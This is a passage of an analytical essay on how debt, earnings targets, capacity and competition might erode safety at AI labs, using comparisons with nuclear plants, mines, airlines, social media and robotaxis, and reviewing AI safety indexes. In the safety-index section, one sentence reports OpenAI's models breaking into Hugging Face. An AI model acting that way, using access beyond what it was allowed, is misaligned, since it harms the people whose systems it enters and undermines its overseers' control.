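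Customers suffer too. Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017) found in *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures* that companies with more debt or a higher risk of bankruptcy were more likely to recall products, and had more frequent and more severe recalls. They also used the credit crisis as a test and found that companies with more debt due at its start had more recalls. However, recalls are an imperfect measure because somebody has to find the fault first, so a company that hides its faults would look safe.

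*Running on Empty?* found that heavily indebted supermarket chains let more products run out to preserve cash for their lenders, even though empty shelves can drive customers away. A heavily indebted AI lab may be even more willing to cut a safeguard that its customers never see, since they are less likely to leave over it.

The measured effects are modest, but a modest effect matters when an accident could be very large. Suppose a lab has a 2% chance each year of an accident that would do $200 billion of harm (both figures are invented). If financial strain raised that chance by a tenth, to 2.2%, the expected harm would rise by $400 million a year. But most of the injuries in these data are things like sprains, bruises and fractures, and nobody knows whether a lack of cash raises the risk of a catastrophe by the same proportion.

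### Profit targets and booms

Now that Anthropic is listed, analysts forecast its quarterly results. In *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) compared injury rates at companies that met or just beat such forecasts with rates at companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. They focused on the first group because some of those companies had probably strained to meet the forecast.

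According to OHS Insider's *New study finds efforts meet financial benchmarks may undermine safety*, about one worker in 24 was injured at companies that only just met their financial forecasts, compared with one in 27 elsewhere. The data cover 2002 to 2011. After allowing for other differences, the injury rate was still 5–15% higher. The extra injuries were associated with heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending, which may include training and supervision. The data can't show what managers intended, and companies that only just meet their forecasts may be under other pressures.

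Caskey and Ozel report in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) that the pattern was weaker in industries with strong unions, in states where injuries cost employers more in compensation, and at companies with many government contracts, which they could lose over a bad safety record. So earnings pressure does less damage when an injury quickly costs the company money or when someone inside the company can object. AI labs have few unions, but their researchers are hard to replace and may have similar bargaining power.

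Being far below a profit target may be less dangerous than being close to it. Peter Madsen studied 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that accidents were most likely when profits were near the airline's goal, according to his university, BYU. The likelihood of an accident fell by 7% for each 10% that profits deviated from the goal in either direction. This partly conflicts with Rose, who found more accidents after bad years. One possible explanation for Madsen's result is that managers who have clearly missed a target gain nothing by rushing to reach it. If so, a lab would be most tempted to hurry a release when doing so could still bring the quarter's results up to target.

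Stock analysts may also help improve safety. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found lower injury rates at companies that more analysts followed, and managers at those companies were more likely to discuss safety on earnings calls. A stock market listing therefore brings scrutiny as well as earnings targets, and studies of ordinary companies don't show which matters more at a frontier lab.

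A boom can also make an industry more dangerous. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, studied American metal mines. World markets set the price of metal, so price changes affect a mine's profits independently of how its managers run it. When prices rose, injuries and breaches of safety rules rose substantially, probably because an hour spent on safety costs the mine more when the ore is worth more. Events that gave mines extra cash without making the ore more valuable reduced injuries. A price boom also brings in extra cash, but the effect of the ore's higher value is stronger.

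Anthropic in 2026 resembled a mine during a price boom. Its $132 billion of cash and investments removed much of the pressure that Cohn and Wardlaw describe, but its chips were fully used for much of the year, so testing competed with paying customers for computing time. *Plant Operations and Product Recalls in the Automotive Industry* found that North American car plants running closer to capacity later had more recalls for manufacturing faults. The comparison between car plants and AI labs is loose, because an automatic filter doesn't get tired when demand is high. But the engineers who design tests and investigate alarms can tire, and the mining results suggest that they could be short of time for this work even in a very rich lab.

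### Nuclear plants and the cost of a shutdown

American electricity reform in the late 1990s and early 2000s created a good test of whether competition makes a dangerous business less safe. Regulators had set utilities' prices to cover their costs. These utilities sold about half of the country's commercial nuclear reactors to independent companies, which had to sell power at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety.

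*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compares the reactors that utilities sold with those they kept, before and after the sales, using a difference-in-differences method to remove changes that affected all reactors. Unplanned power changes, fires, serious enforcement actions and workers' radiation exposure all fell at the sold reactors. They fell even though these reactors ran more, with output up by about 10 percentage points, and so had more opportunities for something to go wrong. But the estimates are imprecise because unsafe events are rare.

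A reactor is expensive to build and cheap to run, so an unplanned shutdown is costly. Suppose a 1,000-megawatt reactor sells power at $50 a megawatt-hour and saves $10 in fuel for each megawatt-hour it doesn't produce. A day offline costs the owner

1,000 × 24 × ($50 − $10) = $960,000.

In an invented example, a 100-day shutdown costs a power plant's owner $96 million before repairs. If $5 million of maintenance reduces the chance of such a shutdown from 10% to 4%, it saves an average of $5.8 million and pays for itself, even if the owner doesn't care about the neighbours. A regulated utility had less reason to prevent a shutdown, because its customers would cover much of the cost.

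Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, dispute how much safety improved. After correcting what they considered errors in method and data, they found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns, and none they could distinguish from chance once they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. The most cautious reading is that competition did not make these reactors measurably less safe. The data can't show how competition affected the risk of a meltdown, because none of the reactors had one.

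Hausman also thinks the result depends on a strict regulator that can close an unsafe plant. Without one, an owner could keep earning money from a faulty reactor. Even a costly shutdown doesn't make the owner count the full damage of a disaster, because American law limits what the owner has to pay. *Preparing for the Improbable* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1987) reports that the Price-Anderson Act required plants to carry about $660 million of cover in 1987. Hausman adds that an owner about to close a plant may skip repairs, since the owner has few future profits to protect.

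An AI lab has a similar reason to fear a shutdown. Anthropic took in about $184 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, and it has to pay for most of its chips even when it isn't making sales. A week without sales would cost it up to $1.3 billion, so a $50 million precaution would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of such a week by about four percentage points. The order that took two of Anthropic's models offline in June 2026 shows that governments can impose this kind of cost.

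Most dangerous failures of an AI model don't stop the lab from selling. If someone uses a model to plan an attack, the model keeps answering everyone else, and the lab may never find out. A nuclear reactor's instruments, by contrast, can shut it down automatically. A lab that withdraws one model can also limit its losses by moving customers to another. If a shutdown would be very expensive, the lab has a strong reason to conceal an incident that might lead to one. Nuclear plant operators have the same incentive, but federal inspectors work on site at every American plant.

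Another difference is that models have short lives. A model due to be replaced next month is a little like a reactor about to close, because the lab gains little by fixing it. But the lab still has some reason to fix it, since it wants customers to buy the successor.

Nuclear companies also monitor one another. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, they set up and funded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* describes as a private regulator. An accident anywhere can turn the public against every reactor, so each company has reason to care how the others run theirs. AI labs fear similar shared blame. But most of the power companies that founded the institute served separate territories and could exchange safety lessons without helping a competitor. AI labs compete for the same customers, and a detailed account of a failure might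 reveal how a lab trains its models.

### Cloud computing and who answers for security

Cloud companies charge for computing and storage by the amount used, much as Anthropic charges for tokens. Their contracts usually divide responsibility for security. The provider protects the data centres and the basic software, and the customer protects whatever it builds on them.

In 2019, an intruder exploited a badly configured firewall to steal the bank Capital One's data on about 100 million Americans from Amazon's cloud. A US banking regulator fined Capital One $80 million but did not fine Amazon. Fining only the customer makes sense if the customer controls the setting that failed. An AI lab could divide responsibility in a similar way, with contracts that make customers responsible for what their agents do. Customers can limit an agent's access and require human approvals, but under such a contract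 they would also pay for faults in the model, which they can't retrain.

A supplier may charge extra for protection, as Microsoft did. In 2023, hackers linked to China read American officials' email through a weakness in Microsoft's cloud. The State Department noticed because it had paid for more detailed activity logs than the basic service included. Under public pressure, Microsoft agreed to give more customers such logs for free. A government review board later called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate.

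Neither case proves that usage pricing caused the weakness, since a flat-fee supplier could also charge extra for logs. Both suggest that a large customer can force a supplier to improve security, but often only after an attack. The banks that negotiated over Anthropic's records did so before any known disaster, which is encouraging, though they were mainly protecting their own data.

### Social media and the price of attention

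Facebook's feed is the longest public record of how advertising affects a product that chooses what people see. An advertising company doesn't always lose money when people spend less time on its product. In late 2017, Facebook showed fewer viral videos and people spent about 50 million fewer hours a day on the site, a drop of roughly 5%. Revenue in that quarter still rose 47% from a year earlier, largely because advertisers paid more for each ad. If people spent less time on ChatGPT, its advertising revenue might not fall either.

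In 2018 Facebook changed its feed to favour posts that prompted comments, shares and reactions. Documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked in 2021 showed that an angry emoji had once counted five times as much as a like. Staff warned that the system rewarded outrage. According to an internal memo from 2020, Mark Zuckerberg would not widely adopt a proposed change to the ranking if it substantially reduced comments, shares and reactions.

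That memo is better evidence of commercial pressure than the feed's effects are, because it describes a choice between a safeguard and a usage target. Later that year, Facebook reduced the weight of the angry emoji to zero, and its data scientists reported that users then saw less misinformation and violence and were just as active. Facebook had taken about three years to adopt this safeguard, even though it apparently had very little effect on usage. A team that treats a usage measure as its goal can reject a precaution because it overestimates how much usage would fall.

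The case doesn't isolate the effect of advertising. Games and video services that charge subscriptions also try to keep people coming back, and Facebook's managers may have wanted more interaction for its own sake. Meta has sold an ad-free subscription in Europe since 2023, so it could compare what its systems show paying users with what they show non-paying users.

### The fibre-optic boom and bills that outlast demand

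In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies laid huge amounts of optical fibre because they expected internet traffic to keep growing extremely fast. Traffic did grow, but far too slowly to fill the cables. A widely quoted 2001 estimate put the share of American fibre in use at under 3%. Prices for capacity collapsed, and several large companies went bankrupt. Equipment makers such as Lucent had lent customers money to buy their products and lost much of it. Broadcom now takes the same risk with its guarantees.

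WorldCom, one of the largest companies to fail, had also leased capacity from other networks under long-term contracts that required payment whether or not it used the lines. When revenue fell short of expectations, its managers recorded billions of dollars of these costs as investments, which made the company look profitable. It went bankrupt in 2002, and its chief executive later went to prison.

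WorldCom's managers, faced with fixed bills and a profit target, lied about how the business was doing. An AI lab in the same trouble might overstate its test results, which outsiders would find even harder to check than its accounts. This is an inference, and WorldCom was an extreme case even in its own industry. The comparison is also limited because fibre networks can't design weapons, so their owners had no comparable safety work to cut.

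The losses from unused AI capacity could also be more permanent. Most of the spare fibre stayed useful for decades, and internet companies later bought it cheaply. Anthropic's big equipment leases last five years, and by then newer chips may do the same work for much less. Its owners and lenders would have less time to wait for demand.

### Boeing and Cruise under pressure to hurry

Boeing had strong incentives to avoid a crash. Aircraft need a certificate before carrying passengers, accidents are impossible to hide, and airlines can refuse to buy a dangerous plane. Boeing still produced the 737 MAX, two of which crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

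Airbus launched a more efficient version of its rival to the Boeing 737 in 2010, and American Airlines ordered hundreds of Airbus jets the following year. Boeing responded by updating the old 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. It added software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading, and left it out of the pilots' manuals. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per plane if pilots of the new model needed simulator training, so it had a strong reason to present the differences from the older model as small.

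The crashes cost Boeing about $20 billion. Requiring simulator training would have cost it $200 million under its promise to Southwest, on an order of 200 planes. If the training had reduced the chance of a $20 billion accident by more than one percentage point, Boeing would have been better off paying the $200 million. The prospect of such a large loss did not protect passengers, presumably because managers thought the danger was much smaller than it was. Managers can find the cost of a delay in a contract, but they have to guess the probability of an accident, and pressure can distort that guess.

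Licensing failed too. The Federal Aviation Administration had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees, some of whom said they felt undue pressure. Embedded evaluators at AI labs would face the same pressure if the labs paid them or could end their access. Airline passengers did little to push for safety, because few choose a flight by it. Savage, a transport economist at Northwestern University, notes that airlines rarely compete openly on safety, even though it may be the most important quality they offer.

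Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, was also expanding quickly in a race with its main rival, Waymo. In August 2023, California allowed Cruise to charge for rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. In October, another car hit a woman and threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi struck her, stopped, and dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permit three weeks later and accused the company of withholding video of the dragging.

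Cruise took all its cars off the road, its chief executive resigned, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business at the end of 2024 after spending more than $10 billion. The injury was serious, but losing the regulator's trust turned it into a disaster for the company. Waymo kept operating and expanding, so most of the commercial damage fell on the careless company rather than the industry. This supports models of AI competition in which a lab bears the losses from its own accidents, at least where outsiders can tell which company caused them.

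Nobody has shown that Cruise's schedule caused one of its robotaxis to drag a woman, but the company's experience suggests that requiring a permit can be a stronger incentive than a fine, because a company without a permit earns nothing. AI labs generally don't need such a permit to sell a model in the United States.

### Where AI labs match and where they differ

The first table compares the features that determine whether a company pays for the harm it causes. "Factories and mines" refers to the studies of workplace injuries.

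| Industry | Who suffers most | How visible failures are | Licence | Liability | Product life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI labs | customers, users and strangers | some are obvious, but misuse is hard to trace | no general licence in the US | largely untested | months |
| Airlines | passengers and crew | accidents are obvious, near misses less so | required | well established | decades for an aircraft |
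| Factories and mines | workers | injury records capture most | varies, with inspections | workers' compensation | years for equipment |
| Nuclear plants | workers and neighbours | instruments and inspectors find many faults early | required | the law caps it | decades |
| Cloud computing | customers and people whose data they hold | often invisible for months | no general licence | contracts leave much of it with customers | years, with constant updates |
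| Social media | users and people they target | hard to separate from other causes | no general licence | US law shields platforms from much of it | constant updates |
| Fibre networks | investors and lenders | unused capacity shows up in the accounts, if they are honest | no limit on how much to build | contracts and bankruptcy law | decades |
| Passenger jets | passengers and crew | crashes are obvious, design faults are not | required | well established | decades |
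| Robotaxis | passengers and other road users | cameras record most accidents | required in California | ordinary road-accident law | years, with frequent updates |

The second table sets out how far each comparison with AI labs holds.

| Industry | Where AI labs match it | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| Airlines | customers can't easily judge safety | airlines have enough accidents to measure, and big labs have more cash than small airlines |
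| Factories and mines | precautions compete with output, especially in a boom | workers know the company that injured them, while a stranger may not know which model an attacker used |
| Nuclear plants | fixed costs make a shutdown expensive | a dangerous model can keep earning money, and no inspector is on site |
| Cloud computing | customers pay by use and control some settings | customers can't repair a fault in the model |
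| Social media | usage targets can outweigh staff warnings | labs also sell to businesses, which notice bad work |
| Fibre networks | companies commit to capacity before demand exists | chips lose value sooner than cables, and AI can cause physical harm |
| Passenger jets | a rival's launch can create pressure to hurry | Boeing had to certify the plane, and its customers kept it for decades |
| Robotaxis | software acts in public, and trust is easy to lose | the regulator could identify the car and withdraw the company's permit |

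## What the evidence cannot show

Rose studied 35 airlines over three decades, and Cohn and Wardlaw had injury records from more than 25,000 workplaces. The United States has only five leading AI labs, and outsiders see little of their safety work. Even if business models strongly affected safety, the public record would contain too little evidence to prove it.

### Few labs and many simultaneous changes

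Anthropic and OpenAI, the only two of the five labs with no business besides AI, came first and second in a July 2026 safety ranking. This may be a coincidence. If business models made no difference and every order were equally likely, these two would take the top two places one time in ten, since there are ten ways to pick two labs out of five. They would take the bottom two places just as often, and people would have treated that as a finding too, so chance would produce one of these two results a fifth of the time.

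It is also hard to learn much from following a single lab over time, because so much changes at once. In the six months from October 2025, OpenAI changed its legal structure, made its models warmer, declared a "code red" over competition and introduced advertising. In February 2026, Anthropic raised $30 billion and dropped its pledge to pause while arguing with the Pentagon. Both companies' models also became more capable, and so more valuable and more dangerous. If a lab grew less careful in such a period, nobody could tell whether the cause was its investors, customers, rivals or new models.

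Founders' views on safety may also shape the business model, rather than the other way around. Amodei presents selling to businesses as a way to keep his values. If cautious founders tend to choose business customers, labs that sell to businesses will be safer on average even if those customers have no influence on safety.

Any claim that commercial pressure changed a particular decision is partly a guess, because no lab can be compared with an otherwise identical company that has a different business model. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. An identical company funded by advertising might have sold the model to everyone, or it might have restricted it for the same reasons.

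### From audited accounts to unnamed sources

The table lists the main kinds of evidence, roughly from strongest to weakest.

| Kind of evidence | What it covers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Audited and filed | Anthropic's annual accounts | no separate line for safety, and quarterly figures are normally unaudited |
| Audited but leaked | OpenAI's accounts for 2024 and 2025 | the public has selected figures without the notes that explain them |
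| Company statements | reasons for pauses, safety's share of compute, run rates | the company chooses what to measure and when |
| Unnamed sources | shorter testing at OpenAI, its revenue in 2026 | readers can't judge what the source knew or wanted |
| Nothing separate | labs inside Google, Meta and SpaceX | the parents' accounts don't show what each model costs or earns |

Zitron reports that OpenAI's leaked accounts show a net loss of $60.35 billion for 2025, but attribute only $38.53 billion of it to OpenAI itself and the rest to other owners' interests. He could not explain a similar deduction in the 2024 accounts. The missing notes would probably explain both deductions.

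The cost of individual models is even harder to find. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) looked for this figure at 13 companies, including all five leading American labs. Only IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, disclosed it. IBM's model cost about $10 million and Writer's $7–8 million, far less than the billions that frontier labs spend on research.

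It is also hard to judge a lab's safety from its finances, even when the financial evidence is good. An auditor can confirm that Anthropic paid for its chips, but not that it used them to test a model thoroughly.

### Why risk warnings are weak evidence of belief

Warnings about risk fill 93 of the 335 pages of Anthropic's first public prospectus. Jay Ritter, an expert on stock market listings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly include long lists of risks. David Hsu of the Wharton business school told CBS that this was "not an ordinary technology risk". They may both be right, since Anthropic had the usual legal reason to disclose risks, even if the risks it described were unusual.

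Lawyers include dangers in a prospectus even when managers consider them remote, because leaving out a serious risk could lead to a lawsuit and adding a paragraph takes almost no effort. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* included a spoof of such warnings, starting with the collapse of civilisation, before Anthropic's or OpenAI's prospectus was public.

A warning is good evidence of belief only if managers who didn't believe it would have left it out. Say that 99% of managers who took extinction seriously would print the warning, and so would 90% of those who didn't. (These figures are invented.) An investor who began with a 50% belief that Anthropic's managers took extinction seriously should then raise it to

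0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.90) = about 52%.

Specific facts in a prospectus, such as Anthropic's delay to pre-training, are more useful, because lawyers don't routinely include them. But even these facts don't reveal the managers' motives.

### What the safety rankings measure

The July ranking comes from the *AI Safety Index* (2026) by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute gathered evidence on 37 indicators for nine companies, and seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, while xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral failed. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and OpenAI made either of its pauses.

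The index mostly measures documents and procedures. Only the "current harms" area, with nine of the 37 indicators, is meant to cover outcomes. Four of those nine are scores on standard safety tests, and others, such as military contracts, concern policy more than measured harm. The Future of Life Institute concedes that this area probably understates the real harm. In the other areas, companies get credit for things like publishing a safety plan or answering the institute's own questionnaire, which four of the nine companies did not answer. Meta ranked fourth overall but got a D- for current harms, below Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which each got a C-.

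Comparing these grades with ownership is partly circular, because companies score higher on one indicator if their legal structure puts safety above profit. However, this doesn't seem to determine the order of the top companies. Excluding the entire governance area, and counting a C as 2.0, the other published grades average about 2.5 for Anthropic, 2.1 for OpenAI, 2.0 for Google DeepMind and 1.0 for Meta.

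The ranking follows business models only loosely. Mistral, like Anthropic, sells largely to businesses, but it came last. Mistral said the framework didn't suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral and the Chinese companies release open-weight models, which people can download, while the top three labs keep their leading models closed. Openness may therefore explain as much of the ranking as revenue does.

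The 100 indicators in the transparency index by Wan and colleagues all measure what companies disclose, so a company could score well by disclosing that it does very little about safety. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but the researchers had made the indicators more demanding. In 2025, IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14.

Companies that sell mainly to businesses seem to disclose more, but other differences between companies may explain this. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the four companies that sell mainly to businesses earned about five times as many points as the others for disclosures about data, compute and other inputs. But three of the four (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) don't compete at the frontier and may have fewer secrets to protect. Amazon, which does, scored in the middle with Anthropic,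 Google, OpenAI and Meta. Meta also fell from first to last among the six companies scored every year, although it depended on advertising throughout.

Wan and colleagues conclude that the scores mainly reflect how much each company values transparency, rather than industry-wide incentives. This doesn't quite follow, because IBM and OpenAI have different things to lose by disclosing the same fact. The study's results also suggest a common incentive. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their models' abilities, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results with the model. The researchers point out that impressive abilities help to sell a model, while known risks may invite lawsuits.

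In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned eight promises companies made in 2023 into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence from 16 companies up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, but some may have protected them well without saying so. Others passed the questions on watermarking sound and images because their models generated neither. The study also can't show what the companies would have done without the promises.

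The table compares the five American labs. The transparency figures are averages across the index's main topics.

| Lab | Main income of the lab or its owner | Safety index, 2026 | Transparency, 2025 | White House promises, to end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | usage fees, mostly from businesses | C+ | 52% | 80% |
| OpenAI | subscriptions and usage fees | C | 38% | 83% |
| Google | advertising | C | 40% | 77% |
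| Meta | advertising | D+ | 37% | 67% |
| xAI | SpaceX's rockets, satellites and chip rental | F | 17% | not scored |

Advertising does not appear to determine a lab's conduct. Google and Meta both rely on it, yet Google is closer to OpenAI than to Meta on the safety index and the White House promises, and all three companies score about the same on transparency. The agreement between the three measures is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they all rely heavily on what companies publish, and two of them share authors and methods.

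A published promise may not last. Twenty companies agreed at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, but eight had not, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published theirs, but the Future of Life Institute reports that all four have since weakened or dropped pledges to pause.

Better outcome data would help, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that developers of frontier models rarely report results on responsible-AI tests. According to the report, the standardised data needed to track progress on fairness, privacy and explainability doesn't exist.

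### Testing time before and after a rival's release

Researchers could study whether a rival's launch makes a lab cut its testing short. For each model, they would need to know when the final version was ready, how many weeks of testing the lab planned at that point, and how many it carried out. They would also need to know how many hours experts spent testing, because automation can shorten testing without making it worse.

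They could then compare models that were still being tested when a rival made a surprise release with models that met no such surprise. If the first group lost an average of two weeks against the plan and the second overran by half a week, the estimated effect of the rival's release would be

−2 − 0.5 = −2.5 weeks.

If labs consistently cut testing time, that would support the claim that competition weakens safety, especially if they mainly cut tests for harm to outsiders. Testing that stayed the same length or grew longer would be evidence against the claim.

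The small number of labs would still be a problem. Five labs with four major models each would provide 20 cases a year. If ten of those models met a surprise and testing times typically varied by two weeks, the uncertainty (standard error) in the comparison would be

2 × √(1/10 + 1/10) = about 0.9 weeks.

The effect would have to exceed roughly 1.75 weeks before chance became an unlikely explanation. Three years of data would lower that threshold to about one week.

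Labs may also expect a rival's launch and plan a short test from the start. The comparison would then show no effect, even though competition had shortened the test.

Government decisions could also distort launch dates. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the American government's request. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says that by December 2026 the Trump administration was in effect approving releases. The date on which a lab finishes its own tests would therefore be a better measure than the launch date.

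Labs have this information but rarely publish it. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI (Super Intelligence) Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Those auditors could record a lab's testing plan in advance, so the lab couldn't rewrite it after a rival's launch.

### Safeguards when chips are scarce and when they are idle

A second test would compare the same lab's safeguards when its chips are fully used and when some are idle. The effect should depend on the safeguard, because testing and heavy filters cost the lab more when its chips are full, while refusals and delays cost it more when some are idle.

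To tell whether a lab adjusts its safeguards in response to cost, researchers would need weekly records of how busy its chips were, how much compute went to tests and filters, and how strict the filters were. They would also have to send each model the same set of borderline requests every week, since real customers' requests change. If test compute fell when chips were busy and refusals fell when chips were idle, the lab would be responding to cost. If neither changed, its safeguards would probably not depend on short-term capacity. They might still depend on cost, because a lab may choose a cheap filter when it designs a model and never adjust it.

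Researchers should measure how much compute a lab uses for safety work rather than its share of the lab's total compute, because that share falls when the lab adds chips for training, even if it cuts no safety tests.

A new model's launch would cause a different problem, because it increases demand for chips and often brings new filters at the same time. Researchers could avoid this by studying changes in capacity unrelated to safety, such as a data centre that opens late because of a faulty power connection.

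Outsiders could run part of this test by sending the fixed requests and treating slow responses and outages as rough signs of scarcity. Anthropic expects the last of its SpaceX capacity in December 2026, which would allow a before-and-after comparison. But the company listed its shares in November and must hire safety auditors by the end of December, so any change in its safeguards could have at least three causes.
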